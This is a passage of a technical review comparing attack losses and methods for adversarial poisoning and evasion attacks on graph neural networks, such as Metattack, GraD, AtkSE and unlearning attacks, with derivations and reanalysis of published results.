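The attacker never examines most of the possible flips, but on small graphs this didn't weaken the attack. With the tanh margin and a 10% budget on Cora ML, PR-BCD left an ordinary GCN with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 66.2% for full PGD. GR-BCD, a greedy version, left 62.2% with masked cross-entropy. GR-BCD needs no learning rate and works with even smaller blocks, but it seldom reverses a flip, which is a drawback against models other than a GCN.

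The sampling made it possible to test the tanh margin on much bigger graphs. On a network of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the accuracy of a model that doesn't use the edges.

### Nodes with several labels

All of these losses assume that each node has exactly one class, which isn't true in some tasks. For example, an account in a payment network may belong to a circular chain of transfers and also send money to an unusually large number of recipients, and a detector should flag both patterns. The margin then has no clear meaning, because there is no single "highest other class" to subtract.

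Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, treat each label as its own yes-or-no question. For $N$ nodes and $C$ labels, with $y_{ic}$ equal to 1 if node $i$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise, their attack loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sigma\big((2y_{ic}-1)\,z_{ic}\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

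The factor $2y_{ic}-1$ is 1 or −1, so the argument of the sigmoid function $\sigma$ acts as a margin for each label and is positive when the model gets that label right. The attacker minimises this loss, unlike the losses above, which it maximises.

The idea is very close to the tanh margin. Since $\sigma(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\tanh(s/2))$, it is a tanh margin for each label with the sign reversed and the logit halved. Halving the logit spreads the weight more widely. At margins of −2, 0.2 and 3, the weights are about 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05 before averaging. The fragile prediction (margin 0.2) therefore gets about five times the weight of the confident one (margin 3), whereas under the tanh margin it gets nearly a hundred times the weight.

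Heijmans and colleagues tested the sigmoid loss on artificial payment networks with 8,192 accounts, about 49,000 transactions and 11 patterns to detect. Their attacker redirects transactions to new recipients, using a version of PR-BCD that can handle several transactions between the same two accounts. They measured the damage by PR-AUC, which summarises how well a detector ranks true cases above false ones. Redirecting 10% of the transactions lowered the average PR-AUC over the 11 patterns from 99% to about 80%. For cycles of five or six accounts, it fell from nearly perfect to below 60%. The attack did more damage than random redirection on almost every pattern. They didn't try other losses on this task, so the results show that the sigmoid loss works, but not that it is the best choice.

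The same paper uses two of the older losses on realistic simulated bank data, where each transaction is either legal or illegal. In the main experiment, criminals can redirect only their own illegal transactions, and only to other accounts involved in laundering. The attack maximises the tanh margin on those transactions, and redirecting half of them cut PR-AUC by up to a fifth. In a second experiment, the attacker can redirect any transaction to any account, and the attack maximises cross-entropy over all transactions. PR-AUC fell by 39% to 70% at a 10% budget, but random redirection alone lowered it by 19% to 64%. The two attackers' powers differ too much for us to tell from these results which loss is better.

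The choice of loss also depends on how the attacker measures success. Geisler and colleagues derived condition I from accuracy, under which an attacker gains nothing more from a node that is already misclassified. PR-AUC depends on the whole ranking, so pushing a missed illegal transaction further down the list can still lower it. An attacker who cares about PR-AUC therefore has some reason to keep working on cases that the detector already gets wrong. With a loss whose gradient fades quickly past the decision boundary, such as the tanh margin, the attack may stop working on those cases too soon.

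Researchers in 2026 have not settled on one loss, even within a single paper. Heijmans and colleagues use the tanh margin, cross-entropy and the sigmoid loss for three different attacks. Geisler and colleagues' setup for PR-BCD uses the tanh margin, but it also assumes that the attacker has access to the true labels and that the victim's weights stay fixed.

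## What changes when the victim is retrained on the altered graph?

In a gray-box poisoning attack, the attacker lacks most of the true labels, and the victim trains on the altered graph, so every edge flip can change the weights as well as the input. Zügner and Günnemann trained one GCN on Cora ML and another on a version with 25% of its edges altered, then swapped the graphs. The model trained on the clean graph scored 85% on that graph and 83% on the altered one. The model trained on the altered graph scored only 52% on the clean one. The altered edges therefore did far more harm when the model trained on them than when they were introduced after training.

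### Metattack, one flip at a time

The attack behind that experiment, from 2019, is usually called Metattack. Its surrogate model is Nettack's linear GCN with the softmax restored, $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$. The attack runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate model on the clean graph and use it to predict a class for every unlabelled node. These pseudo-labels stay fixed from then on.
2. Draw new random weights and train the surrogate model on the current graph for 100 steps of gradient descent, using only the known labels.
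3. Compute the attack loss of the trained model and differentiate it with respect to every entry of $A$, going back through all 100 training steps. The result is the meta-gradient.
4. Multiply each entry by $1-2A_{uv}$, which is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one. This estimates how much the attack loss would rise if the attacker flipped that pair.
5. Flip the pair with the highest score, provided that no node loses its last edge and the distribution of degrees stays nearly the same. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

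A 5% budget on Cora ML allows 399 flips, so the attack needs about 400 training runs, rather than one for every candidate.

Meta-Train computes the attack loss on the labelled nodes, while Meta-Self computes it on the unlabelled nodes using their pseudo-labels. Both train the surrogate model only on the known labels, with the same training loss. The next table gives the accuracy reported in 2019 for a GCN trained on the altered graph, with a 5% budget.

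| Attack | Cora ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 71.5% | 93.6% |
| First-order (treats the trained weights as constants) | 82.8% | 71.7% | 92.2% |
| DICE (random flips guided by all the true labels) | 82.0% | 71.1% | 88.8% |
| Meta-Train | 78.0% | 69.7% | 83.7% |
| Meta-Self | 75.5% | 65.4% | 77.5% |
| Meta-gradient with the true labels | 79.0% | 65.8% | 74.4% |

Computing the attack loss on pseudo-labels (Meta-Self) generally reduced accuracy more than computing it on the labelled nodes (Meta-Train) on all three graphs, though not for every victim. On Cora ML, Meta-Train was slightly stronger against a column network, whose architecture differs from the surrogate's, leaving it with 78.3% accuracy compared with 79.7% after Meta-Self.

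When Yoon and colleagues reran Meta-Self in 2024, a GCN kept 76.4% on Cora ML and 65.9% on Citeseer, close to the original figures.

The last row of the table shows that using the true labels instead of pseudo-labels made the attack weaker on Cora ML, which is surprising because some pseudo-labels are wrong. The reason may be that cross-entropy directs flips at nodes that are already misclassified. Pseudo-labels are the surrogate model's own predictions, so at the start nearly every node counts as correctly classified. With the true labels, about one node in six on Cora ML starts out misclassified, and flips aimed at those nodes cause no new errors. The true labels did help on Polblogs, where the clean model makes few mistakes. Zügner and Günnemann didn't test this explanation.

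### Two ways for an edge to raise the loss

The meta-gradient is easiest to derive for plain gradient descent. Let $\alpha$ be the learning rate, and write each training step as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sur}}(\theta_t, A).$$

After $T$ steps the attack loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}(\theta_T, A)$. The edge $A_{uv}$ appears in it twice, once in the graph that the model reads and once inside $\theta_T$, because the weights depend on the graph that produced them. The chain rule separates the two:

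$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{dA_{uv}} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial A_{uv}}}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{\left(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{d\theta_T}{dA_{uv}}}_{\text{training effect}}.$$

The direct effect is what an evasion attacker would compute, with the weights held still. For the training effect, the attacker differentiates the training step itself:

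$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA_{uv}} = \left(I - \alpha H_t\right)\frac{d\theta_t}{dA_{uv}} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial A_{uv}}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sur}}(\theta_t, A).$$

Here $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the surrogate training loss with respect to the weights. The recursion starts from zero because the random initial weights don't depend on the graph. At each step, the last term adds the edge's new influence on the weights, and the factor $I-\alpha H_t$ multiplies the influence from earlier steps, which may shrink it. The first-order attack in the table ignores the edge's effect on training and achieves almost nothing.

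The labelled nodes get their special role from that last term. For the linear surrogate model, let $r_j$ be row $j$ of $\hat{A}^2X$, that is, the features that node $j$ has gathered from its surroundings. With $p_j$ for the predicted probabilities and $y_j$ for the true class written as a row of zeros with a single 1, the gradient is

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sur}} = \sum_{j\in\mathcal{V}_L} r_j^{\top}\,(p_j - y_j).$$

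The sum runs over labelled nodes only, so a flip can influence training only by changing some labelled node's $r_j$. It therefore has no effect on training unless one of its endpoints lies within two steps of a labelled node. The influence tends to be largest when an endpoint is itself labelled.

The formula also bears on which partners an attacker picks. One training step changes the logits of any node $i$ by

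$$-\alpha\sum_{j\in\mathcal{V}_L}(r_i\cdot r_j)(p_j-y_j),$$

so a labelled node pulls node $i$ towards its own class in proportion to how similar their gathered features are. Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, use a similar expression to argue that attackers link nodes whose neighbourhoods have dissimilar features. The step from the formula to the choice of edges is informal, but their experiment on the heterophilic graph Chameleon supports it. The nodes' own features couldn't separate Metattack's edges from ordinary ones, while the features of their neighbours could.

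### A toy graph with one weight

Suppose a graph has 1,000 nodes and no edges. Half the nodes are red with a feature of 1, and half are blue with a feature of −1. The model averages each node's feature with those of its neighbours, multiplies the average by a single weight $w$, and predicts red if the product is positive. One step of logistic regression from $w=0$ with a step size of 2 sets $w$ to the mean, over the labelled nodes, of the averaged feature times the true colour (1 for red, −1 for blue). On the clean graph, $w=1$ and every node has a margin of 1.

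Now the attacker links one red node to one blue node, which averages both nodes' features to zero. The table shows how much this lowers the total margin of the unlabelled nodes.

| Ends of the new edge | Weight frozen | Retrained, 10% labelled | Retrained, 50% labelled | Retrained, 90% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unlabelled nodes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One labelled, one unlabelled | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
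| Two labelled nodes | 0 | 18 | 2 | 0.2 |

With 100 labelled nodes, spoiling one of them lowers the retrained $w$ by only 0.01, but 900 unlabelled nodes depend on $w$. An attacker that treats the weights as fixed misses this effect and prefers to link two unlabelled nodes. When most nodes are labelled, each has little influence on $w$ and few unlabelled nodes are affected, so linking two unlabelled nodes becomes the better attack even if the victim retrains.

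The toy model is limited because a smaller $w$ lowers every margin without changing any prediction. A real model has thousands of weights, which an attacker can use to tilt the decision boundary as well as weaken the scores.

The toy example may also explain a result from the Metattack variants that need less computation. Exact meta-gradients require second derivatives and a stored copy of the whole training run, so Zügner and Günnemann also tried summing ordinary gradients over the training steps, treating the weights at each step as constants. On Citeseer, this version cut a GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 68.2% when it used the labelled nodes, but only to 71.4% when it used pseudo-labels on the unlabelled nodes. Exact meta-gradients gave the opposite ranking. When the gradient ignores how flips affect training, a loss on the unlabelled nodes favours only flips that damage those nodes directly,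 while a loss on the labelled nodes favours flips that also happen to disturb training. This explanation is only partial, because the two versions did about equally well on Cora ML.

### Where the flips go on Citeseer and Cora

Yoon and colleagues counted the flips on Citeseer with a 5% budget and 10% of the nodes labelled. The counts are averages over runs.

| Attack | Two labelled nodes | Labelled and unlabelled | Two unlabelled nodes |
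|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 4.0 | 54.0 | 121.5 |
| PGD with Carlini-Wagner | 7.0 | 55.0 | 115.5 |

Both nodes are unlabelled in about 81% of this graph's node pairs, so roughly 148 flips would fall on such pairs if flips were chosen at random. Metattack placed almost none there, and even PGD slightly favoured pairs with a labelled node, placing 68% of its flips between unlabelled ones.

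To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues measured the two effects separately. The direct effect was similar in size for all kinds of pair, while the training gradients were far larger for pairs with a labelled node. They also trained the surrogate model once, froze its parameters and ran the attack again. The flips spread to pairs of unlabelled nodes, which is consistent with the frozen column of the toy table, but the victim lost less accuracy than under ordinary Metattack. Raising the share of labelled nodes also spread the flips more widely.

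Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective*, had already reported that flips on Cora concentrate on edges involving training nodes. At a 5% budget, Metattack made 13 flips between training nodes, 238 between a training node and a test node, and 2 between test nodes. The corresponding counts for their PGD attack were 70, 172 and 3, which contradicts Yoon and colleagues' claim that only meta-gradient attacks behave this way.

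The two PGD attacks probably computed their losses on different nodes. Li and colleagues found that an attack places its edge flips at training nodes when the loss is computed on labelled nodes, and at test nodes when it is computed on pseudo-labelled nodes. When the weights are frozen, a flip has only a direct effect, which is limited to nodes within the edge's reach. A PGD attack that tries to raise the loss on labelled nodes must therefore flip edges near them, however many there are. So "concentrates on labelled nodes" can describe the result of two different mechanisms.

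### Is the concentration a defect?

Metattack ignores four fifths of the possible flips, and Yoon and colleagues think some of those might do serious damage. They call this a bias towards training nodes and attribute it to the surrogate training loss, which covers only those nodes.

Li and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to the concentration. They describe each node by its "community feature", the average feature over the node and its neighbours. For each class, they compare the distributions of this feature among training and test nodes using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. They argue that an attack succeeds by increasing this divergence, so that the model learns from neighbourhoods unlike those it is tested on. A fixed number of flips distorts a small set more than a large one. For a simplified graph with two classes,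 equal degrees and normally distributed features, they prove that adding a given number of edges from training nodes to nodes of the other class separates the distributions more when the training set is smaller.

Their main evidence comes from experiments on Cora that vary the size of the training set and keep the attack budget at 10%. Each score below is a group's share of the flips divided by its share of the original edges, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal.

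| Training nodes | Train-train score | Train-test score | Test-test score | Clean accuracy | After Metattack | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.9 | 4.9 | 0.007 | 83.6% | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 87.2% | 83.1% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 93.7% | 79.4% | 93.5% |

These scores for Metattack's flips even out when half the nodes have labels and then reverse, much as in the toy example. PGD kept attacking training nodes throughout and became nearly harmless. Metattack targets the nodes where a flip lowers the most margins, which happen to be the training nodes in the usual split, so "bias towards training nodes" is a poor name for what it does.

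Li and colleagues tested whether the flips matter because of their effect on the training nodes or on the test nodes by making Metattack's edges between the two groups one-way. The attack on a GCN became stronger than the original when only the training nodes received information through these edges, and much weaker when only the test nodes did. The first result specifically supports the idea of a distribution shift between training and test nodes, since corrupting both groups in the same way might make them alike again. The graph-swapping experiment fits this idea less well, because the poisoned weights scored even lower on the altered graph than on the clean one.

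The same idea improved DICE, which does little damage even though it uses every true label. When Li and colleagues restricted its random flips to the neighbourhood of the smaller group, it became clearly more damaging. On ogbn-arxiv, a large citation graph with about 54% of its nodes in the training set, the smaller group was the test set.

The evidence that the concentration is a defect is weaker. Freezing the parameters removes both the concentration and the attacker's information about training, so we can't tell from the resulting weaker attack whether the concentration itself helps or hurts. Better evidence comes from Yoon and colleagues, who kept the meta-gradient, added a contrastive term for unlabelled nodes to the surrogate training loss, and lowered a GCN's accuracy by a further 0.4 to 2 points on four graphs. Most of Metattack's strength seems to come from the labelled nodes, and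 a wider search adds a little. But the new term also changes the surrogate model's weights, so even this small gain may not come from the wider search.

Neither account stresses that concentrating the changes around training nodes makes them easier for a defender to find. Li and colleagues restricted GNNGuard, a defence that removes suspicious edges, to the edges around training nodes. With a 20% budget on Cora, its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 75.9%.

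### GraD: a different attack loss in the same attack

Metattack's cross-entropy loss has the same weakness as in evasion attacks, and retraining doesn't remove it. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two classes. An edge flip lowers one node's probability for its pseudo-label from 0.7 to 0.2, so the model now misclassifies it, and leaves a neighbour at 0.6. The attacker should move on to the neighbour, but the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a probability $p$ has size $1/p$, so the misclassified node gets a weight of 5 and the neighbour 1.7.

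Their attack, GraD, multiplies each node's cross-entropy by its current probability, treated as a constant, and the two factors cancel. The attacker then simply maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}} = -\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}_U} p_{v,\hat{y}_v},$$

where $\hat{y}_v$ is the pseudo-label. Liu and colleagues describe this as treating all nodes equally, which is true of probabilities but not of logits. The derivative of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 0.5 and fades on both sides. In the example the neighbour gets 0.24 and the misclassified node 0.16. Their own plots show the same pattern, with the largest gradients at middling confidence.

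With two classes, $p = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\tanh(m/2))$, where $m$ is the logit margin for the pseudo-label. GraD's loss is then a tanh margin with the logit margin halved, the same curve that Heijmans and colleagues later used for each label. GraD was developed for poisoning separately from the work of Geisler and colleagues, and its loss is close to the one they recommend.

In the 2023 experiments, with a 5% budget and a GCN as the victim, GraD reduced accuracy on Cora to 71.4%, compared with 75.8% for Meta-Self. GraD also did better on Citeseer (55.8% against 60.4%) and Polblogs (69.5% against 75.8%), but its advantage on Cora ML was only 1.2 points. Against GraphSAGE, a GNN that combines neighbours differently, GraD was slightly weaker than Meta-Self on Polblogs.

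The 2024 rerun by Yoon and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for GraD. On Cora, accuracy was 76.8% after GraD and 76.9% after Meta-Self. On Citeseer, GraD was the weaker attack, leaving accuracy at 66.4% compared with 65.9% for Meta-Self. GraD's only clear lead was 1.5 points on Polblogs, so a general advantage is hard to defend. Unlike the earlier experiments, the rerun used only the largest connected component of Cora and Citeseer, which may explain some of the disagreement.

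On Citeseer, GraD made 6 flips between labelled nodes, 175 between labelled and unlabelled nodes, and 0.5 between unlabelled nodes, almost exactly like Metattack. GraD changes how much each unlabelled node's prediction counts but not the surrogate's training loss, so the most effective way to change those predictions is still to flip edges attached to labelled nodes.

### AtkSE: can the attacker trust the gradient?

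Even a well-chosen attack loss helps little if its gradient ranks the edges wrongly. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, identifies three sources of error and proposes an attack, AtkSE, to reduce them.

One source of error is that an edge jumps between 0 and 1, while the slope is measured only at its present value and can change along the way. In the toy graph, a red node with a fractional link of strength $a$ to a blue node has a gathered feature of $(1-a)/(1+a)$. The slope at $a=0$ is −2, but adding the whole edge lowers the feature by only 1, so the estimate is twice the true change. For a deletion, the slope at $a=1$ gives half the true change. Averaging over neighbours therefore leads the slope to overestimate the effect of insertions and underestimate that of deletions, most of all for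 nodes with few neighbours. This might be part of the reason that about 80% of Metattack's flips on Cora ML were insertions. Li and colleagues offer another reason, proving that under certain conditions insertions separate the training and test distributions more than deletions do.

AtkSE samples the slope at several points between 0 and 1 and averages the results:

$$g_{uv} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial A_{uv}}\,dA_{uv} \approx \lambda\sum_{s=1}^{1/\lambda}\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}}{\partial A_{uv}}\right|_{A_{uv}=s\lambda}.$$

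Here $\lambda$ is the spacing of the samples. For a single edge, the integral is the loss with the edge minus the loss without it, which the attacker could compute directly. Sampling helps because one backward pass gives the slopes for a batch of candidates. Doing this for every pair would still take too much compute, so AtkSE first uses the ordinary gradient to shortlist pairs. It doesn't retrain the surrogate model at the intermediate values, so the integral corrects the direct effect but leaves out how the weights would change.

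Random initial weights cause another error. Liu and colleagues retrained the surrogate model 500 times on one graph and recorded the gradients of two edges. The gradients averaged about 0.004 and 0.007, and flipping the second edge did more damage. But the two distributions overlapped, so gradients from a single training run could put the edges in the wrong order. Averaging over several runs would fix this but take several times as much training. AtkSE instead adds a fraction of the previous round's gradient to the current one. This needs no extra training, because a single flip barely changes the graph and the previous gradient is still useful.

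The remaining source is small random noise in the features, which makes an edge's gradient fluctuate. AtkSE uses slightly altered copies of the graph to make the ranking steadier.

The diagnosis behind AtkSE is more convincing than the attack itself. Liu and colleagues reported stronger attacks in 2022, but when Yoon and colleagues reran AtkSE, it was weaker than Metattack on all four graphs. On Citeseer it lowered a GCN's accuracy only from 73.9% on the clean graph to 72.0%. Yoon and colleagues used the published code and settings, but AtkSE has several extra settings that may need tuning for each graph. On Citeseer, it put 162.5 of its flips between labelled and unlabelled nodes and none between unlabelled ones. This is probably due to its shortlist of edges, since the later steps can only reorder the edges on it.

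### Pseudo-labels in an attack through deletion

*Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) applies the same two-level method to a victim whose weights change without retraining. Privacy laws such as the GDPR can oblige a company to delete a user's data, and retraining a model after each request is expensive. Many proposed systems instead use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained weights to remove the influence of the deleted nodes. The attacker adds carefully designed nodes to the training graph, waits for the owner to train on it, and then asks the owner to delete those nodes.

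With gradient ascent, one of the simpler unlearning methods, the owner raises the model's loss on the deleted nodes $\Delta\mathcal{V}$:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{un}} = \theta_{\mathrm{inj}} + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{v\in\Delta\mathcal{V}} \ell_v(\theta_{\mathrm{inj}}).$$

Here $\theta_{\mathrm{inj}}$ are the weights after training on the graph with the injected nodes, $\eta$ is a step size and $\ell_v$ is the loss on node $v$. The attacker wants a high loss on the unlabelled nodes under $\theta_{\mathrm{un}}$ but a normal one under $\theta_{\mathrm{inj}}$, so that nobody notices the attack before the deletion. The attacker also doesn't want deletion requests from ordinary users to cause the damage.

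All of these aims concern nodes whose true classes the attacker doesn't know, so Zhang and colleagues use pseudo-labels from a surrogate model, as Metattack does. Metattack uses them only to measure damage, but this attacker also needs them to check that the model still works before the deletion, so a wrong pseudo-label can distort both the damage estimate and the check. The attacker doesn't know the owner's unlearning method either, and simulates it with gradient-based updates on the surrogate model.

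Zhang and colleagues report that small deletion requests greatly reduced accuracy across several GNNs and unlearning methods. Full retraining would defeat this attack because the new model would train on a graph without the injected nodes.

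## Can link prediction or graph reconstruction stand in for node classification?

Pseudo-labels are guessed classes that let an attacker target unlabelled nodes. *Surrogate as Teacher* (2026) criticises hard pseudo-labels, which assign each node a single class, because they ignore uncertainty and can amplify the surrogate model's errors. Its proposed attack, MetaDist, instead uses soft pseudo-labels, which are class probabilities from a "teacher" model. The teacher keeps refining these probabilities as the graph changes, and the attacker maximises the divergence between them and a "student" model's predictions.

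Link prediction needs no guessed labels, because the graph shows which nodes are linked. On a homophilic graph, a model that predicts links well probably also captures something about classes, so the attacker hopes that damaging link prediction will also damage node classification.

### The graph autoencoder and its loss

A graph autoencoder turns each node into a short vector, called an embedding, and then predicts the edges from the embeddings alone. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Link Prediction Adversarial Attack*, describe the usual version, which Kipf and Welling introduced. Two GCN layers without the softmax produce an embedding $h_v$ for each node $v$. The predicted probability of an edge between $u$ and $v$ is

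$$\hat{p}_{uv} = \sigma\!\left(h_u^{\top} h_v\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Embeddings that point in the same direction have a large inner product, so the model predicts an edge between them. The link reconstruction loss compares these predictions with the adjacency matrix:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{link}} = -\sum_{u,v}\Big[w\,A_{uv}\ln \hat{p}_{uv} + (1-A_{uv})\ln(1-\hat{p}_{uv})\Big], \qquad w = \frac{N^2-\sum_{uv}A_{uv}}{\sum_{uv}A_{uv}}.$$

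This is cross-entropy again, with "edge" and "no edge" as the two classes. The weight $w$ compensates for the scarcity of edges, since a model that never predicted an edge would still classify more than 99.8% of the pairs correctly. On Cora $w$ is about 674, so missing one real edge adds as much to the loss as wrongly predicting 674 absent ones with the same confidence.

### Attack loss or training loss

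The attacker can use the link loss to rank edges or to train the surrogate model. As an attack loss, it directs the attacker to whichever flips make the reconstruction worse. As a surrogate training loss, it usually appears as an extra term,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sur}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{link}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the cross-entropy on the labelled nodes and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The attacker still ranks edges by the damage to classification, but does so on a model that has also learned to predict links.

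With cross-entropy alone, only flips near labelled nodes can affect the surrogate model's weights. Adding the link loss lets any flip in the graph affect them, because that loss covers every pair of nodes. Yoon and colleagues wanted Metattack to consider flips between unlabelled nodes, so they discuss the link loss as the straightforward option.

Using $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{link}}$ as an attack loss raises a different problem. The adjacency matrix enters the loss twice, as the input from which the model computes the embeddings and as the labels. An attacker who measures the loss on the altered graph therefore changes the labels with every flip. With the embeddings and $w$ held fixed, inserting an edge to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 raises the loss by about 3,100 on Cora, although no node has changed class. Deleting an edge with a probability of 0.99 lowers the loss by about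 2, because a heavily weighted term drops out of the sum. The weight $w$, which balances training, thus pushes such an attacker strongly towards insertions. Measuring the loss against the clean graph avoids this, since a flip then changes the loss only through the embeddings.

### Where links and classes disagree

The link loss and the classification loss conflict on unlinked pairs of nodes from the same class and on linked pairs from different classes. Suppose each embedding has two coordinates, which are also the node's scores for the classes red and blue. A good classifier might put every red node at (2, 0) and every blue node at (0, 2).

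| Pair | Embeddings that classify well | Link loss | Embeddings with a lower link loss | Link loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two red nodes, no edge | (2, 0) and (2, 0) | 4.02 | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.69 |
| Red and blue node, edge | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0.69$w$ | (1.41, 1.41) for both | 0.02$w$ |

For the first pair, the embeddings with the lower link loss make the classifier label one of the red nodes blue. For the second pair, they give both nodes equal scores for the two classes, so the classifier can't choose a class for either node. Training on the link loss can therefore make a surrogate worse at node classification, the task the attacker wants the victim to fail at, and so less useful for finding the edges that matter to the victim.

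But a third coordinate that the classifier ignores would remove the conflict in both cases. The two red nodes could be at (2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −2), which have an inner product of 0, and the linked pair at (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2), which have an inner product of 4. Hidden layers often have enough dimensions for this, but there is no spare coordinate if the attacker computes the link loss directly from the class scores.

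The two losses can also agree on average. Suppose Cora's seven classes were equally large and 80% of its links joined papers in the same class. Each paper would have about 386 others in its class but links to only about three of them, so nearly all pairs within a class would be unlinked. Yet if the embeddings could record only a node's class, the weighted link loss would be lowest with a predicted link probability of 0.85 for two papers in the same class and 0.19 for two in different classes. The link loss would then pull papers in the same class together and push different classes apart, much as a classification loss does. The two losses start to conflict when the model has enough freedom to fit individual links, because that means separating papers in the same class that don't cite each other and drawing together papers in different classes that do. On a graph where nodes rarely link to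 others in their own class, the link loss could conflict with classification even on average.

### Adding the link loss to Metattack

The most direct evidence comes from a 2024 experiment by Yoon and colleagues, who added the link loss to Metattack's surrogate training loss and left its attack loss unchanged. The attack flipped 5% of the edges, and they then trained a GCN on the altered graph. The table gives the GCN's mean accuracy and standard deviation over five runs. Higher accuracy means a weaker attack. The last two columns give the change divided by its standard error, $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/5}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations and the runs are assumed to be independent.

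| Graph | Metattack | With link loss | Change | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 76.9 ± 0.6 | 77.9 ± 0.7 | +1.0 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Citeseer | 65.9 ± 1.3 | 70.2 ± 0.4 | +4.3 | 0.61 | 7.1 |
| Polblogs | 76.6 ± 0.5 | 75.8 ± 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.38 | −2.1 |
| Cora ML | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 76.9 ± 2.0 | +0.5 | 1.07 | 0.5 |

With so few runs, the ratio has to exceed about 2.3 to 2.6 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, or about 3 to 4 after correcting for four comparisons. Only Citeseer meets the stricter threshold. A GCN trained on the clean Citeseer graph scores 73.9%, so the attack with the link loss had less than half of Metattack's effect. Cora is borderline. The change on Cora ML could easily be noise, and on Polblogs the attack became slightly stronger, but not significantly.

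Yoon and colleagues conclude that the link loss doesn't help an attacker, and that giving the losses on labelled and unlabelled nodes the same goal is crucial. Their results show that adding the link loss doesn't reliably strengthen the attack and can seriously weaken it. They don't show that the link loss generally weakens the attack, and they give little evidence of why it did so on Citeseer. The node pairs above suggest one possible mechanism, but Yoon and colleagues didn't measure how often the two losses conflicted in the surrogate model. They counted flipped edges only for Metattack and a contrastive version of it. The link loss may therefore have failed to widen the search to unlabelled nodes, or it may have widened the search but led to poor choices there.

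They also don't seem to have tuned the link loss as carefully as their contrastive losses, which beat plain Metattack on all four graphs. For the contrastive losses, they searched for $\lambda$ in steps of 0.1 between 0 and 1. They describe no such search for the link loss, and the result on Citeseer suggests they didn't do one. A grid that starts at 0 includes plain Metattack, so an attacker who tuned the link weight for attack strength would have set it to 0 rather than accept a result 4.3 points worse. The size of $\lambda$ matters a lot because $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{link}}$ can be a sum over millions of pairs or an average over them. Depending on which it is, the same $\lambda$ could make the link loss dominate the cross-entropy or have almost no effect.

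The link loss harmed the attack more on graphs with fewer links per node. The average node has 3.5 links on Citeseer, 4.1 on Cora, 5.7 on Cora ML and 27 on Polblogs. One possible reason is that when a node has only three or four links, the absence of a link to another node carries almost no information about class, while a node's community is fairly clear when it has dozens of links. Polblogs also has just two classes and no node features, so a model can learn only from the links. Four graphs are too few to establish this, but it would be easy to test by removing some of the links from a dense graph and repeating the experiment.

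### Attacking DeepWalk's reconstruction error

Some attackers use reconstruction as the attack loss. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, attacked DeepWalk, a method that learns node embeddings from random walks, without labels or features. Nodes that often occur close together on the same walks get similar embeddings, which people can use for classification, link prediction or other tasks. The attacker doesn't know which task will follow, so they aim to make the embeddings worse in general.

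Random walks are awkward to attack because the attacker can't differentiate through the sampling of a walk. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid the walks with a result that Qiu and colleagues published in 2018. Under certain assumptions, DeepWalk is equivalent to compressing the matrix

$$\hat{M} = \ln\big(\max(M,1)\big), \qquad M = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{T\,b}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{T}P^r\right)D^{-1}, \qquad P = D^{-1}A.$$

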